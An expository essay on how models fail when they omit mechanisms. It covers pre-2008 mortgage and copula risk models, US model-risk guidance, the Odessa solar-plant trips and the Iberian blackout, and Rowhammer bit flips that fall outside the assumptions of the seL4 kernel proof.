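A model of mortgage defaults typically uses information that a borrower can document, such as a credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house (the loan-to-value ratio). A loan officer may also learn things that are hard to document, for example that a borrower's job is insecure. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) argues that lenders stopped collecting this second kind of information once they could sell their loans, because investors could not verify it and so would not pay for it. Borrowers with a given credit score were then riskier than before.

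Lenders sold on about 30 per cent of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85 per cent in 2006. Over the same period, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios went from explaining about 3 per cent of the variation in interest rates to almost 50 per cent. This suggests that lenders were setting rates with less and less private knowledge of the borrower. The average credit score in the sample rose from 611 to 636, so borrowers looked more creditworthy by that measure.

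Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict how many later loans would default within two years. For loans made in 2004, the model predicted about 6 per cent, but 13.9 per cent defaulted. National house prices did not fall within two years of those loans, so falling prices cannot explain the error. For loans made in 2005 and 2006, the researchers refitted the model each year to all earlier loans, and then also added the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known.

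| Average underprediction, in percentage points | 2005 loans | 2006 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to 1997–2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Model refitted every year | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted, with actual later house prices | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Falling prices therefore account for a large part of the error on these loans but leave roughly half of it unexplained.

In an ordinary test of the model, Rajan and colleagues fitted it to the earliest low-documentation loans and used it to predict defaults on similar loans from 1999 and 2000. The average error was close to zero, so an analyst in 2001 would have had good reason to trust the model.

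The study is limited because its data cover the market as a whole and do not show how many loans each lender sold, and because other things changed in those years too. It partly addresses this by comparing loans within the same years. From 2003 onwards, the errors were larger for borrowers with little documentation, for whom a loan officer's private knowledge would have mattered most, although they lived largely in the same areas as other borrowers.

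### Forced sales

The copula and VaR both treat market prices as unaffected by a bank's own trades. Suppose a bank owns $100 of securities, funded with $96 of debt and $4 of its own capital, and its lenders limit its assets to 25 times its capital. If prices fall by 1 per cent, the bank has $99 of securities and $3 of capital. To return to the limit, it must sell $24 of securities. If other banks hold the same securities and are selling too, prices might drop another 1 per cent. The bank's remaining $75 of securities then loses $0.75, and it must sell another $18.

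VaR limits can have the same effect. When prices swing more widely, a bank's measured VaR rises, and traders who were within their limit now exceed it and have to sell.

Coval and colleagues list fire sales among the reasons investors recovered less on mortgage securities than the models had assumed. One index, launched in 2007, tracked 20 BBB-rated securities backed by subprime loans from around that time. Its price fell from a high of 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008. Defaults account for much of that fall, but there is no clean way to measure the share due to forced selling.

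A smaller episode in May 2005 had already shown the risk of many investors exiting the same position at once. Hedge funds had sold insurance on the lowest tranches of corporate CDOs and bought it on the middle ones, in proportions that would offset general changes in credit quality under the copula model. When Standard & Poor's cut the debt of Ford and General Motors to junk that month, many funds tried to exit the trade together. Insurance on the lowest tranches became more expensive and insurance on the middle ones cheaper, so the funds lost money on both halves of a trade that was hedged under the model.

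### Lending that responded to the models

The models also helped create the loans that later defaulted. A pool of risky mortgages could back mostly AAA notes, and investors bought these in great quantities because they paid more than AAA corporate bonds. International rules added to the demand by letting banks hold half as much capital against AAA securities as against other investment-grade ones. Coval and colleagues argue that this demand made mortgages unusually cheap and fuelled the housing boom. New subprime lending rose from $96.8 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, when it made up 22 per cent of all new mortgages.

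During the boom, feedback between credit and house prices made the models look better. Easy credit pushed up prices, so a borrower in difficulty could sell the house at a profit or refinance. Defaults stayed low, and the rating agencies could cite the low defaults to support their next ratings. The same growth in credit was raising house prices so high that they could fall a long way.

### Whether the users knew

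The journalist Felix Salmon (2009), in *Recipe for Disaster*, blamed Li's copula formula for helping to bring down the financial system and wrote that warnings about its limits had been largely ignored. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *'A device for being able to book P&L'*, dispute that bankers trusted the copula blindly. They had interviewed eight quants before the crisis, five of whom gave an opinion of the model. Four were critical, including some who had helped develop it. The fifth, a junior quant at a hedge fund, came closest to defending it but said it underestimated extreme events.

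These quants kept using the copula model because of how banks paid their traders. A bank that sells a ten-year contract for 100 and values it at 95 wants to book the profit of 5 immediately, because that raises the year's bonuses. Accountants allowed this only if the valuation rested on observable market data and the contract was properly hedged. The copula met both conditions because everyone else was using it. A trader with a better model would have had hedges that looked wrong to the risk department, and might have lost money for years before market prices moved into line with the model. One quant called the copula a device for booking profit. J.P. Morgan's staff had devised the standard version, but the bank adopted it internally only a year later, after other firms had.

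Some people at the rating agencies also had doubts. In emails that the US Securities and Exchange Commission published in 2008, an analyst at one agency complained that its model did not capture "half" of the risk in a deal.

A better formula alone probably would not have prevented the crisis, since the people who knew the formula best already distrusted it. But they objected mainly to the correlation skew, the thin tails of the bell curve and the lack of a proper hedging argument, which had little to do with housing. They knew the model was flawed, but that did not mean they knew which cause of failure it omitted. The quants were also working mainly on pools of corporate debt, whereas the worst losses came from mortgage CDOs, and Fitch was confident of its model for those as late as March 2007.

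Incentives also don't explain why banks kept so many of the notes. When the market closed in late 2007, investment banks still held hundreds of billions of dollars of low-quality assets, and UBS had regarded its senior tranches as safe. A trader could profit from a bad model and leave, while the bank still held the notes. Most likely, bonuses kept a distrusted model in use, and the mechanisms missing from it left banks unaware of how much they could lose on the assets they kept.

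### A system that reacts to its model

Widespread use of a rating model changes the market that the model describes. Loan officers changed their behaviour because investors relied on credit scores, and house prices responded to credit that the ratings had made cheap. The air around the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, by contrast, would have behaved the same whichever theory Moisseiff had used. The closest engineering parallel is de Havilland's strength test on the Comet's cabin, which altered the metal being tested, but only in that one specimen.

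In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that relationships in past data can break down when a new policy changes how people behave, a point economists call the Lucas critique. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) distinguishes a model that forecasts well under existing conditions from one whose answers still hold when conditions change. In its hypothetical example, an AI trading system trained on decades of falling interest rates learns to hold long-term bonds, which gain value when rates fall, and keeps holding them after rates start to rise.

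A risk model's domain of validity can shrink through use, because relying on the model can weaken the market it describes, whereas trusting a load test does not weaken the steel rod. The default model of Rajan and colleagues was accurate for loans made when few lenders sold them on, but relying on such models encouraged lenders to sell more of their loans.

MacKenzie and Spears describe how banks' use of the same model made its errors harder to see. Most banks priced CDOs with the same copula and similar inputs, so the copula was a good guide to the next day's price, as quants recognised at the time. Testing the model against market prices was therefore partly a test of whether other banks were using it too. Issuers also had a reason to design securities that the rating models would overrate, an example of how optimisation tends to exploit a model's errors.

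### Supervisors' guidance on model risk

After the crisis, the Basel Committee required banks to add a second VaR figure, calculated from a year of severe market stress. It later decided to replace VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, because VaR does not measure how large a loss beyond the limit might be. Both changes make banks hold more capital against events like those of 2008. Both measures still rely on past market data, so they miss any mechanism that has not yet affected markets.

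In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued broader guidance on the use of models in April 2011, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The agencies defined model risk as the possibility of harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused models. They asked banks to check whether a model's concept was sound, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with outcomes. They also called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with enough expertise and independence to force changes. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, adopted the same guidance in 2017.

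Of these requirements, reviewing a model's concept comes closest to searching for omitted mechanisms, because the reviewer does not have to wait for a bad outcome. A reviewer might have asked a mortgage modeller what would happen if house prices fell everywhere. But the guidance applied to banks, not to the rating agencies, which are regulated by the Securities and Exchange Commission and where the mortgage models did the most damage.

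On 17 April 2026 the three regulators replaced SR 11-7 with narrower guidance. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the documents they withdrew, including 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. The new guidance applies chiefly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, which should match their checks to the size of the risk. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC as saying that the guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards". According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but will act if poor model management contributes to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

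Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) explains that the guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on a user's behalf, but covers other AI models. The regulators plan to ask for information about AI models, including the excluded ones, before deciding on further measures. Until then, banks must decide for themselves how to review the excluded models. A supervisor who can act only after weak controls have led to unsafe practice has less influence over a model that still passes its backtests, as most VaR models did until 2007.

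## Solar plants that disconnected when grid models said they would not

On 9 May 2021 a surge arrester failed at a gas-fired power station near Odessa, Texas, and caused a short circuit that lasted about a twentieth of a second. Solar plants up to 200 miles away then cut their output by 1,112 megawatts, about a quarter of the solar power on the Texas grid at the time. Software and relays inside the plants had reacted to the disturbance, although the short circuit itself had not disconnected any of them. The grid operator's models had not predicted this reaction.

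### How operators test a grid before a fault

A short circuit lowers the voltage over a wide area until circuit breakers isolate it, and nearby power stations have to keep running through the dip. If too many disconnect, the rest cannot meet demand, the grid's frequency falls, and the operator has to cut off customers. Engineers check for this with dynamic simulations, which calculate how voltages, frequency and power stations would respond in the seconds after a given fault. Operators use the results to set limits on how they run the grid.

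The owner of each power station submits a model of it for these simulations, usually with the manufacturer's help. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, reviews a new plant in three stages. It studies the plant's effect on the grid before the owner signs a connection agreement, then collects more data and checks that the model behaves reasonably, and finally checks live measurements from the plant. In May 2020 ERCOT added tests of how the models respond to disturbances, and from March 2021 owners also had to show that the settings in their models matched those on the installed equipment. Neither change applied to plants that were already connected.

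ERCOT repeats its stability studies every quarter. *Odessa Disturbance* (2021) reports that these studies had covered faults like the one on 9 May, but that none had predicted the loss of the solar plants. The report is by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid, and its regional partner, the Texas Reliability Entity (Texas RE).

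### Inverters and the two kinds of simulation

Solar panels produce direct current, which an inverter converts to the grid's alternating current by turning electronic switches on and off very quickly. A conventional generator has a heavy rotor that the grid keeps synchronized. An inverter has no rotor, so its software uses a phase-locked loop to track the grid's voltage wave and times the current to match.

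The software also contains protection settings, the conditions under which the inverter switches itself off. NERC standard PRC-024-3 defines a band of voltages and frequencies within which these settings should not disconnect a plant. But the standard's voltages apply where the plant joins the grid, while each inverter reacts to the voltage at its own terminals. NERC's auditors also checked the owners' documents rather than how the plants performed.

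Planners usually run simplified, positive-sequence simulations. Grid power travels on three wires, each with its own voltage wave. These simulations replace the three waves with one balanced wave and update its size and timing about every quarter of a cycle, or four milliseconds. An electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation follows the actual wave on each wire in steps of microseconds, and can include the inverter's own control code. It needs much more computing time and information about each plant.

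Suppose a voltage spike lifts the peak of one wave by 30 per cent for one thousandth of a second. The root-mean-square voltage, the kind of average that the simplified method uses, rises by only 4 per cent over that cycle. An inverter that trips whenever the voltage at any instant reaches 1.3 times its normal peak would switch off, but the simplified simulation would show almost nothing unusual.

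### What tripped the plants in 2021

NERC and Texas RE asked the owners for records and sorted the lost output by cause. They also assessed which causes of tripping each kind of simulation can represent. The table combines the lost output with these assessments.

| Cause | Output lost | Simplified simulation | EMT simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-locked loop lost track of the grid | 389 MW | no | yes |
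| Voltage spike at the inverters | 269 MW | no | yes |
| Inverters paused during the dip and recovered slowly | 153 MW | not rated | not rated |
| Voltage spike at relays on the plant's own cables | 147 MW | no | yes |
| Inverters misread the frequency | 48 MW | no | yes |
| Relay on a plant cable reacted to low frequency | 21 MW | no | no |
| Unknown or not analysed | 85 MW | – | – |

Simplified simulations therefore could not represent the causes of at least 874 MW of the loss, or 79 per cent.

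The largest cause affected two plants with inverters from the same manufacturer. These inverters shut down if the grid's wave suddenly shifted by 10 degrees, arriving about half a thousandth of a second early or late, and then waited five minutes before restarting. This shutdown rule was separate from the settings engineers normally review when they check whether a plant will stay connected through a fault. The manufacturer told investigators that other protection was enough to prevent damage and that it had already disabled the rule in new inverters. It removed the rule from existing plants only if the owner asked.

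Some of the other settings had no clear purpose either. One plant lost 147 MW because relays on its cables tripped at 1.2 times normal voltage, and its owner could not say what the relays were protecting. Several owners said they had chosen their settings to comply with PRC-024, although the standard only sets the conditions under which protection must not act and does not require anyone to install protection.

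ERCOT also learned that one make of inverter stopped its current during faults but left its output capacitors connected. Capacitors supply reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Supplying it raises the local voltage. The investigators calculated that 50 such inverters would supply about 40 megavars (the unit of reactive power) with no way to adjust it. This may have contributed to some of the overvoltage trips.

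The Texas grid's frequency fell from 60 to about 59.8 hertz after the loss, then recovered. The investigators were more concerned about so many plants reacting unexpectedly to an ordinary fault than about the size of the loss.

### Detailed models without the trip rules

NERC and Texas RE recommended electromagnetic transient (EMT) studies for every new plant with inverters, but were too optimistic in arguing that such studies should have caught all the problems found at Odessa and in earlier disturbances. According to their own evidence, 15 of the 18 affected solar plants whose models ERCOT reviewed already had an EMT model on file. When ERCOT tested the models with high voltages and sudden phase shifts, neither the EMT models nor the simplified ones reproduced the tripping of several plants. ERCOT had not yet validated the EMT models against measurements, and they seemed to lack the thresholds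 and hard-coded logic that had switched off the inverters.

The phase-shift rule suggests that simulation speed was not the only obstacle. NERC and Texas RE list "phase jump tripping" separately from loss of the phase-locked loop, and say that even simplified simulations can represent it. A rule that shuts down an inverter after a 10-degree shift sounds very much like a phase jump trip. If so, adding one line to the simplified model might have revealed a large part of the loss.

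The investigators distinguish a model's fidelity, meaning whether it includes the plant's controls and protection, from its quality, meaning whether its parameters match the installed settings. Checking the submitted parameters against the plant cannot reveal poor fidelity, because a model that omits a trip rule has no parameter for that rule. Sixteen of the 18 solar plants used standard library models, which are written for many makes of inverter and are unlikely to include one manufacturer's special rule.

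The mechanism missing from these models was designed deliberately, unlike the wind forces at Tacoma or the cracks in the Comet. Someone had chosen the 10-degree threshold and written it into the inverter's software. The manufacturer knew the rule, the owner submitted the model and ERCOT ran the simulations, but nobody had to compare the model with the software. Several owners told the investigators that their plants had "operated as designed". The inverters had, so a search for faulty equipment would not have found the problem. Asking the manufacturer for every condition that could switch off the inverter would have cost far less than a wind-tunnel programme.

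### The 2022 disturbance and the new standards

Another fault near Odessa, on 4 June 2022, cut solar output by about 1,700 MW, roughly 50% more than in 2021. ERCOT (2022) compared the plants that had tripped both times. One had lost 150 MW in 2021 when its phase-locked loops lost synchronization with the grid. Its owner had that trip function disabled, but in 2022 the plant lost 133 MW when a different function tripped on jumps in the phase of the voltage. Another site, still unchanged in June 2022, lost 64 MW to overvoltage in 2021 and 56 MW to a phase jump in 2022.

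An inverter switches off as soon as one of its shutdown rules is triggered, so the record of a trip doesn't show whether other rules would also have switched it off. Engineers could have found the second rule by reading the software, but in the field it appeared only after the first was removed.

The phase-jump rule also had a purpose, which was to protect repair crews. If a fault separates a solar plant and some nearby homes from the rest of the grid, the plant can keep feeding a line that the crews believe is dead. A sudden jump in phase is one sign of such a separation, and inverters needed this kind of protection, called anti-islanding, to pass UL 1741, an American safety certification. At a large plant on the transmission grid, a distant fault triggered the same rule even though the plant was still connected. The manufacturer recommended raising the threshold from 15 to 35 degrees or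 disabling the rule, but again the owner had to request the change.

Even a model that includes every rule can go out of date when an inverter's software changes. In 2022 some inverters also tripped because their controls drove the current above its rating during the fault. The remedy was new software that changes how the inverter switches during a fault, and NERC's *2022 Odessa Disturbance Webinar* notes that the EMT model must be updated to match. Technicians were installing the software only at plants whose owners asked for it.

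NERC had warned about such behaviour in four reports on similar solar losses in California since 2016 and in two guidelines on inverter plants, in 2018 and 2019. The investigators of the 2021 event found that most owners knew about the guidelines but were not following them. In March 2023 NERC sent owners of large solar plants an alert with recommended actions. According to Daily Energy Insider's *NERC releases Inverter-Based Resource Performance Issues Alert*, owners had to answer a set of questions by 30 June, but NERC "strongly" recommended the actions without requiring them.

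In October 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees NERC, ordered it to write mandatory standards for inverter plants in stages up to November 2026. The standards were to cover performance, data sharing, model validation and grid studies. NERC issued an alert at its highest level in May 2025, and that July the commission approved a standard that requires inverter plants to ride through disturbances. Performance rules like this help even where the models are poor, because an owner whose plant trips is in breach whether or not anyone predicted it. But the breach occurs only once the plant trips, so planners still need accurate models to know beforehand what a fault will do.

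NERC and Texas RE conceded that an EMT simulation of the whole Texas grid would take significant work, and that thorough studies conflict with the goal of connecting plants quickly. Texas had about 7,200 MW of solar plants at the time of the first disturbance, and developers had signed agreements to connect about 25,000 MW more by 2023.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Solar plants also disconnected during the blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, but investigators did not trace the blackout to terms missing from a model. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, ran the official investigation through a panel of 49 experts led by engineers from Austria and Hungary.

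According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the voltage on the Spanish grid began to vary noticeably at about 10:30. Around midday, power began swinging back and forth across the European grid. The Spanish and French operators damped the swings with agreed measures that reduced the load on some lines. Lightly loaded lines produce more reactive power than they consume, so the voltage rose, although it stayed within limits. Spain's operator, Red Eléctrica, had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had been low during the swings. Staff switch the reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was in use.

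| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are all disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

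The first three losses were wind, solar panel and solar-thermal plants. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and tripped more plants, according to Power Magazine. The automatic defences disconnected customers, which helps when there is too little generation but does not lower a high voltage.

Spain's renewable plants could not steady the voltage because they ran at a fixed power factor, which keeps their reactive power in constant proportion to their output. For example, a plant set to absorb 20 megavars for every 100 MW absorbs 100 megavars at 500 MW but only 40 at 200 MW, whatever the voltage. The panel also found that some conventional power stations did not follow the operator's reactive power targets as closely as the rules required, and they faced no financial penalty for it. Many generators' protection settings broke the rules or did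 not suit the grid's needs. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, while Portugal allowed only 420 kV. Spain's higher limit left little room before plants disconnected.

Red Eléctrica (2025) had put more of the blame on the power stations. It said the reactors worked correctly but could not replace the continuous voltage control that certain plants were required to provide. This is hard to reconcile with the panel's finding that two-fifths of the reactor capacity was not in use. The Spanish government's own report, also from June 2025, found that the operator had scheduled too little voltage control, that some power stations had not absorbed the reactive power they should have, and that some plants had disconnected improperly. Sanchez Molina, in *Shedding light on the Iberian blackout*, judges that the panel's conclusions fundamentally agree with the government's.

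The blackout also prompted a public argument about Spain's reliance on renewables (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026). Red Eléctrica denied that the cause was a lack of inertia (the resistance of heavy spinning generators to changes in frequency) and said the grid had more inertia that day than ENTSO-E recommends. The panel's findings support the narrower criticism that Spain's rules did not require renewable plants to respond to voltage.

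The panel therefore blames operating practice, the rules and plant compliance together. Its simplified diagram of root causes does not include a faulty model, and the summary of its recommendations mentions modelling only under oscillations. Simulation may have played a minor part, though. The EPRI (2025) presentation and a later study by the same American institute, the Electric Power Research Institute, cover planning. EPRI notes that voltage planning depends on accurate models and timely reassessment, and that the number of voltage-controlling units scheduled that day was the lowest of 2025. One generator had dropped out the night before, and nobody had replaced it.

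The protection settings are the closest parallel with Odessa. A planner who assumed that every plant followed the rules would have overestimated how high the voltage could go before plants began to disconnect. The main weakness, however, was already known. Spanish rules had for many years required renewable plants to be capable of voltage control, but the operator did not plan to start using that capability until the last quarter of 2025.

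## Memory-chip errors beneath formally verified software

The grid models at Odessa only approximated the software inside the inverters. Computer scientists can describe a program far more exactly, because its source code has a defined meaning, and they can sometimes prove mathematically how it will behave. The proof still relies on a model of the computer that runs the program, in which memory usually keeps each value until the program changes it. But in many memory chips made since about 2010, heavy use of one part of the chip can alter data stored in another.

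### What the seL4 proof establishes

An operating system's kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, so a mistake in it can undermine everything else on the computer. seL4 is a kernel small enough for a complete proof. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code always behave as the specification requires, using Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a proof.

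The proof compares three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract says what each operation does, for example that the scheduler runs any program that is ready. The second adds how, with queues and priorities, and the third is the C code. Each description refines the one above it, which means that it does nothing the upper one forbids. To prove this, the researchers define when a state s of the lower description matches a state σ of the upper one, and then show for every step:

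if s matches σ, and the lower description moves from s to s′, then the upper one can move from σ to some σ′ that matches s′.

A kernel that starts in a matching state therefore stays in one. The proof also covers programs running on the kernel, whatever changes they make to the memory they can access, so it holds for faulty and malicious programs as well as well-behaved ones. Later proofs extended to the machine code on some processors and showed that the kernel stops programs from changing data without authorisation.

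seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers take on trust. The list includes about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and devices that write to memory directly. The hardware must also work as the formal model predicts, within its operating conditions. If the hardware is faulty or a cosmic ray changes memory, the developers write, the predictions of the proof do not apply. They know that one assumption on the list is false. The proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the model includes every channel for information, and it leaves out timing.

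Results so far suggest that faults in verified software lie mostly in the parts the proofs leave out. The seL4 developers report no functional defects in the verified code since 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. They also cite a study of C compilers, the programs that turn C into machine code, which spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. In early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which the study had found no errors that produced wrong code. The study had found bugs in the middle stage of every other compiler, but none in CompCert's.

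### Rows that disturb their neighbours

Most computers use dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The cells sit in rows, and the chip switches on a whole row to read or write any part of it. Charge leaks away, so the memory system refreshes every row at least every 64 milliseconds. Switching a row on or off changes the voltage on its wire, which makes some cells in nearby rows leak faster. If a cell loses too much charge before its next refresh, its bit flips. Engineers call this effect Rowhammer.

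In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) tested 129 memory modules from the three major manufacturers and found that repeatedly activating a row caused errors in 110 of them (85 per cent). All the tested modules from 2012 and 2013 were vulnerable. As few as 139,000 activations caused an error, and in the worst module about one cell in 1,700 was susceptible. Each activation takes about 50 nanoseconds, so a row could be activated roughly 1.3 million times between refreshes, about nine times the number needed to cause an error in the weakest cells.

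The team also ran a program with no special privileges that only read from memory. It flipped between 59 and about 22,900 bits on one 2-gigabyte module, depending on the processor.

Manufacturers had known since the first commercial DRAM chip that cells could disturb each other. They improved the isolation between cells and screened finished chips for disturbance errors, but faulty chips still reached customers. Intel was filing patents on "row hammer" by 2012. Like buckling in the steel rods, these errors appear only beyond a threshold, so a memory test that writes each value and reads it back a few times does not detect them.

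Chips have become more susceptible to Rowhammer as their cells have shrunk, because a smaller cell holds less charge. *JENGA* (2026), a study of how some protections can upset the timing of real-time systems, lists two related effects, RowPress and ColumnDisturb. RowPress comes from keeping a row switched on for a long time and needs far fewer activations than Rowhammer.

### Newer memory and graphics processors

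DDR5, the current generation of memory, resists Rowhammer better than its predecessors. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered its built-in protection and found considerably fewer blind spots than in the previous generation, but they still bypassed it. Google, which contributed to the work, reports in *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* that this was the first time a program on a standard DDR5 desktop had been shown using flipped bits to gain privileges it should not have. According to Tom's Hardware, the team tested 15 modules, all made by SK hynix between 2021 and 2024, so the study provides little evidence about other makers' memory. In *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks*, Heckel, Weissteiner and colleagues (2025) urge the field to use larger and more varied samples and to replicate published work more often.

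The number of bit flips found in a graphics card's memory can depend heavily on the test. *GPUHammer* (2025) reported eight flipped bits on an NVIDIA A6000 card and none on two other models. *GPUThor* (2026) tested the A6000 and three similar cards with a more effective method and found 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte, up to 23,500 times the earlier density. The earlier count of eight therefore mostly reflected the limits of the test.

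Error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data, was supposed to handle the remaining flips. The usual kind corrects one wrong bit in a block and detects two, but three can pass unnoticed. *GPUThor* recorded its flips with ECC off and grouped them by 16-byte block. It found 387 double flips, which ECC could detect but not correct, and two triple flips that would have corrupted data silently. The A5000 card accounted for 306 of the doubles and both triples.

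Multiple flips in the same block become much rarer as the density of flips falls. For illustration, if a fraction p of bits flip at random, a 128-bit block has two wrong bits with a probability of about 8,128 × p² and three with about 341,000 × p³. At 377,000 flips per gigabyte, this gives roughly a thousand double flips and two triple flips in every gigabyte. At a density 23,500 times lower, a million gigabytes would contain about two double flips and practically no triples. ECC therefore looked like a full solution in 2025. OSG (2026), an American consortium for research computing, notes in a security bulletin that ECC had reportedly stopped two earlier demonstrations on graphics cards, and that NVIDIA has since updated its guidance. Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, says ECC reduces the performance of these cards by roughly 10 per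 cent, and adds that nobody had reported criminals using Rowhammer.

Manufacturers have several other protections. Cojocar and Leong (2026), in *Rowhammer*, review them for Intel.

| Protection | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Target row refresh | The chip looks for heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early | Researchers have bypassed it on DDR4 and DDR5 |
| Refresh management | The memory controller gives the chip extra time for refreshes | The chip may be unable to work out which rows need them |
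| Refresh by the controller | The controller itself picks the rows to refresh | It must know which rows are physically next to each other |
| Per-row activation counting | The chip counts how often each row switches on | Optional in DDR5, and it slows memory down |

The third row of the table relies on a model of which memory rows are physically adjacent. Chipmakers shuffle the numbering of rows and replace defective ones with spares, so two rows with neighbouring numbers may be far apart. A controller that assumes they are adjacent can refresh the wrong row. Intel tests modules for this and asks manufacturers for more accurate maps. Cojocar and Leong also say that resistance to Rowhammer has not been a standard part of memory validation.

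### A sound proof and a false assumption

In seL4's model of C, memory is a function m that gives the byte stored at each address. When a program writes the value v to address a, the new memory m′ satisfies

m′(a) = v, and m′(b) = m(b) for every other address b

and reading changes nothing. The first study of Rowhammer showed that real chips break both rules. Berger and Naseredini (2026), in *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer*, point out that conventional definitions of programming languages share this assumption, so the problem reaches well beyond seL4.

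Suppose the kernel keeps a record saying that program P may write to block 20 of memory. In binary, 20 is 10100. Heavy use of a nearby row of memory cells flips the last bit, and the record now says 10101, which is 21, a block that belongs to another program. When P tries to write to block 21, the kernel reads the record and allows the write, as its specification requires for that record. The kernel's code has worked correctly, but P has changed data it was not authorised to change.

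The proof contains no mistake either. It shows that if a state matches the specification, the kernel's next step leads to another state that matches. The flipped bit changed the state between two steps, which the proof does not cover. The theorem is that the kernel meets its specification if the hardware behaves like the model. It remains true when the hardware behaves differently, but then it guarantees nothing about the kernel's behavior.

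The assumption may well have been true of the chips on sale in 2009. *RowHammer* (2016), a summary by the team behind the 2014 study, dates the earliest affected module to 2010, although the sample went back to 2008. The proof stayed the same while manufacturers packed cells more densely. In the terms used for the steel rods, the chips moved out of the model's domain of validity.

Rowhammer is also a worse problem for a proof than the cosmic rays that seL4's developers mention. Cosmic rays strike at random, so an engineer can estimate how often they will flip a bit and decide whether the risk is acceptable, but Rowhammer flips depend on what programs do. The seL4 proof allows for a malicious program that does anything within its own memory, but in the model that program has no way to reach outside that memory.

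None of the studies above tested seL4. Their findings concern memory chips and matter to the kernel only where it runs on affected ones.

### Stating the assumption and protecting it

One response is to keep the proof unchanged, write down the assumption, and build hardware that makes it true. seL4's developers list their assumptions, which gives others a few specific questions to investigate instead of a vague doubt about a large system. But their hardware assumption is only that the hardware works correctly, which would not have led a reader to Rowhammer. A more useful assumption would be that accessing one memory row never changes another, which a chipmaker could test.

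Hardware protection covers every program on the machine at once and needs no new proofs, but it takes up some speed and memory and depends on measurements of how many activations cause an error. In 2014 Kim and colleagues proposed one of the simplest schemes, in which the memory system occasionally refreshes a row's neighbours, at random, when the row is activated. If a given neighbour is refreshed with a probability of 1 in 1,000 each time, for example, the chance of 139,000 activations without a refresh is about 1 in 10⁶⁰. If smaller cells lowered the threshold to 10,000 activations, the chance would rise to about 1 in 22,000, and a program could make enough attempts to cause an error within seconds. The scheme would then need a higher refresh rate, and its designers would have to know that the threshold had fallen.

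Per-row activation counting is more dependable because it tracks every row. Google says that LPDDR6 (memory for mobile devices) and future versions of DDR5 will include it, but that DDR5 systems in use in 2025 did not support it. Per-row counting also needs the right threshold, and a counter that recorded only activations would underestimate RowPress. Outsiders can rarely check such protections because manufacturers keep the details secret, though it helps that DDR5 now includes an optional test mode for the counters.

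### Extending the model to the chip

The other response is to include the physics in the proof. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who proposed "Provably Safe AI" with the physicist Max Tegmark in 2023, uses Rowhammer as an example. In comments on *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 summary of his discussion with Ben Goldhaber, Omohundro says "the attackers are winning" against human-designed protections. He would like AI and formal methods to be used to design chips that provably implement the intended digital behaviour. He also suggests formally modelling a memory chip's electromagnetic and material physics, so that engineers could identify all dangerous patterns of memory use and translate software into equivalent versions that avoid them.

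If this proposal worked, it would replace a series of patches with a general argument. But a translator protects a machine only if every program on it has been translated, since one untranslated program can corrupt the others' memory. The physics is also less settled than the proposal needs. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) compared transistor simulations with measurements on real DDR4 chips. For one common form of Rowhammer, the best earlier simulation predicted flips only from 1 to 0, while bits in real chips flip in both directions. The paper's own simulations matched the measurements only after they included details such as the uneven distribution of defects that trap charge. Whether the simulated RowPress matches at all depends on the density of one kind of trap. A proof built on the earlier physics would have been wrong about which bits can flip.

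Even a correct model of the design would leave out differences between individual chips. An 8-gigabyte module has about 69 billion cells, and manufacturing makes a few of them unusually weak. A proof would need a bound on the weakest cell, and only tests can supply one.

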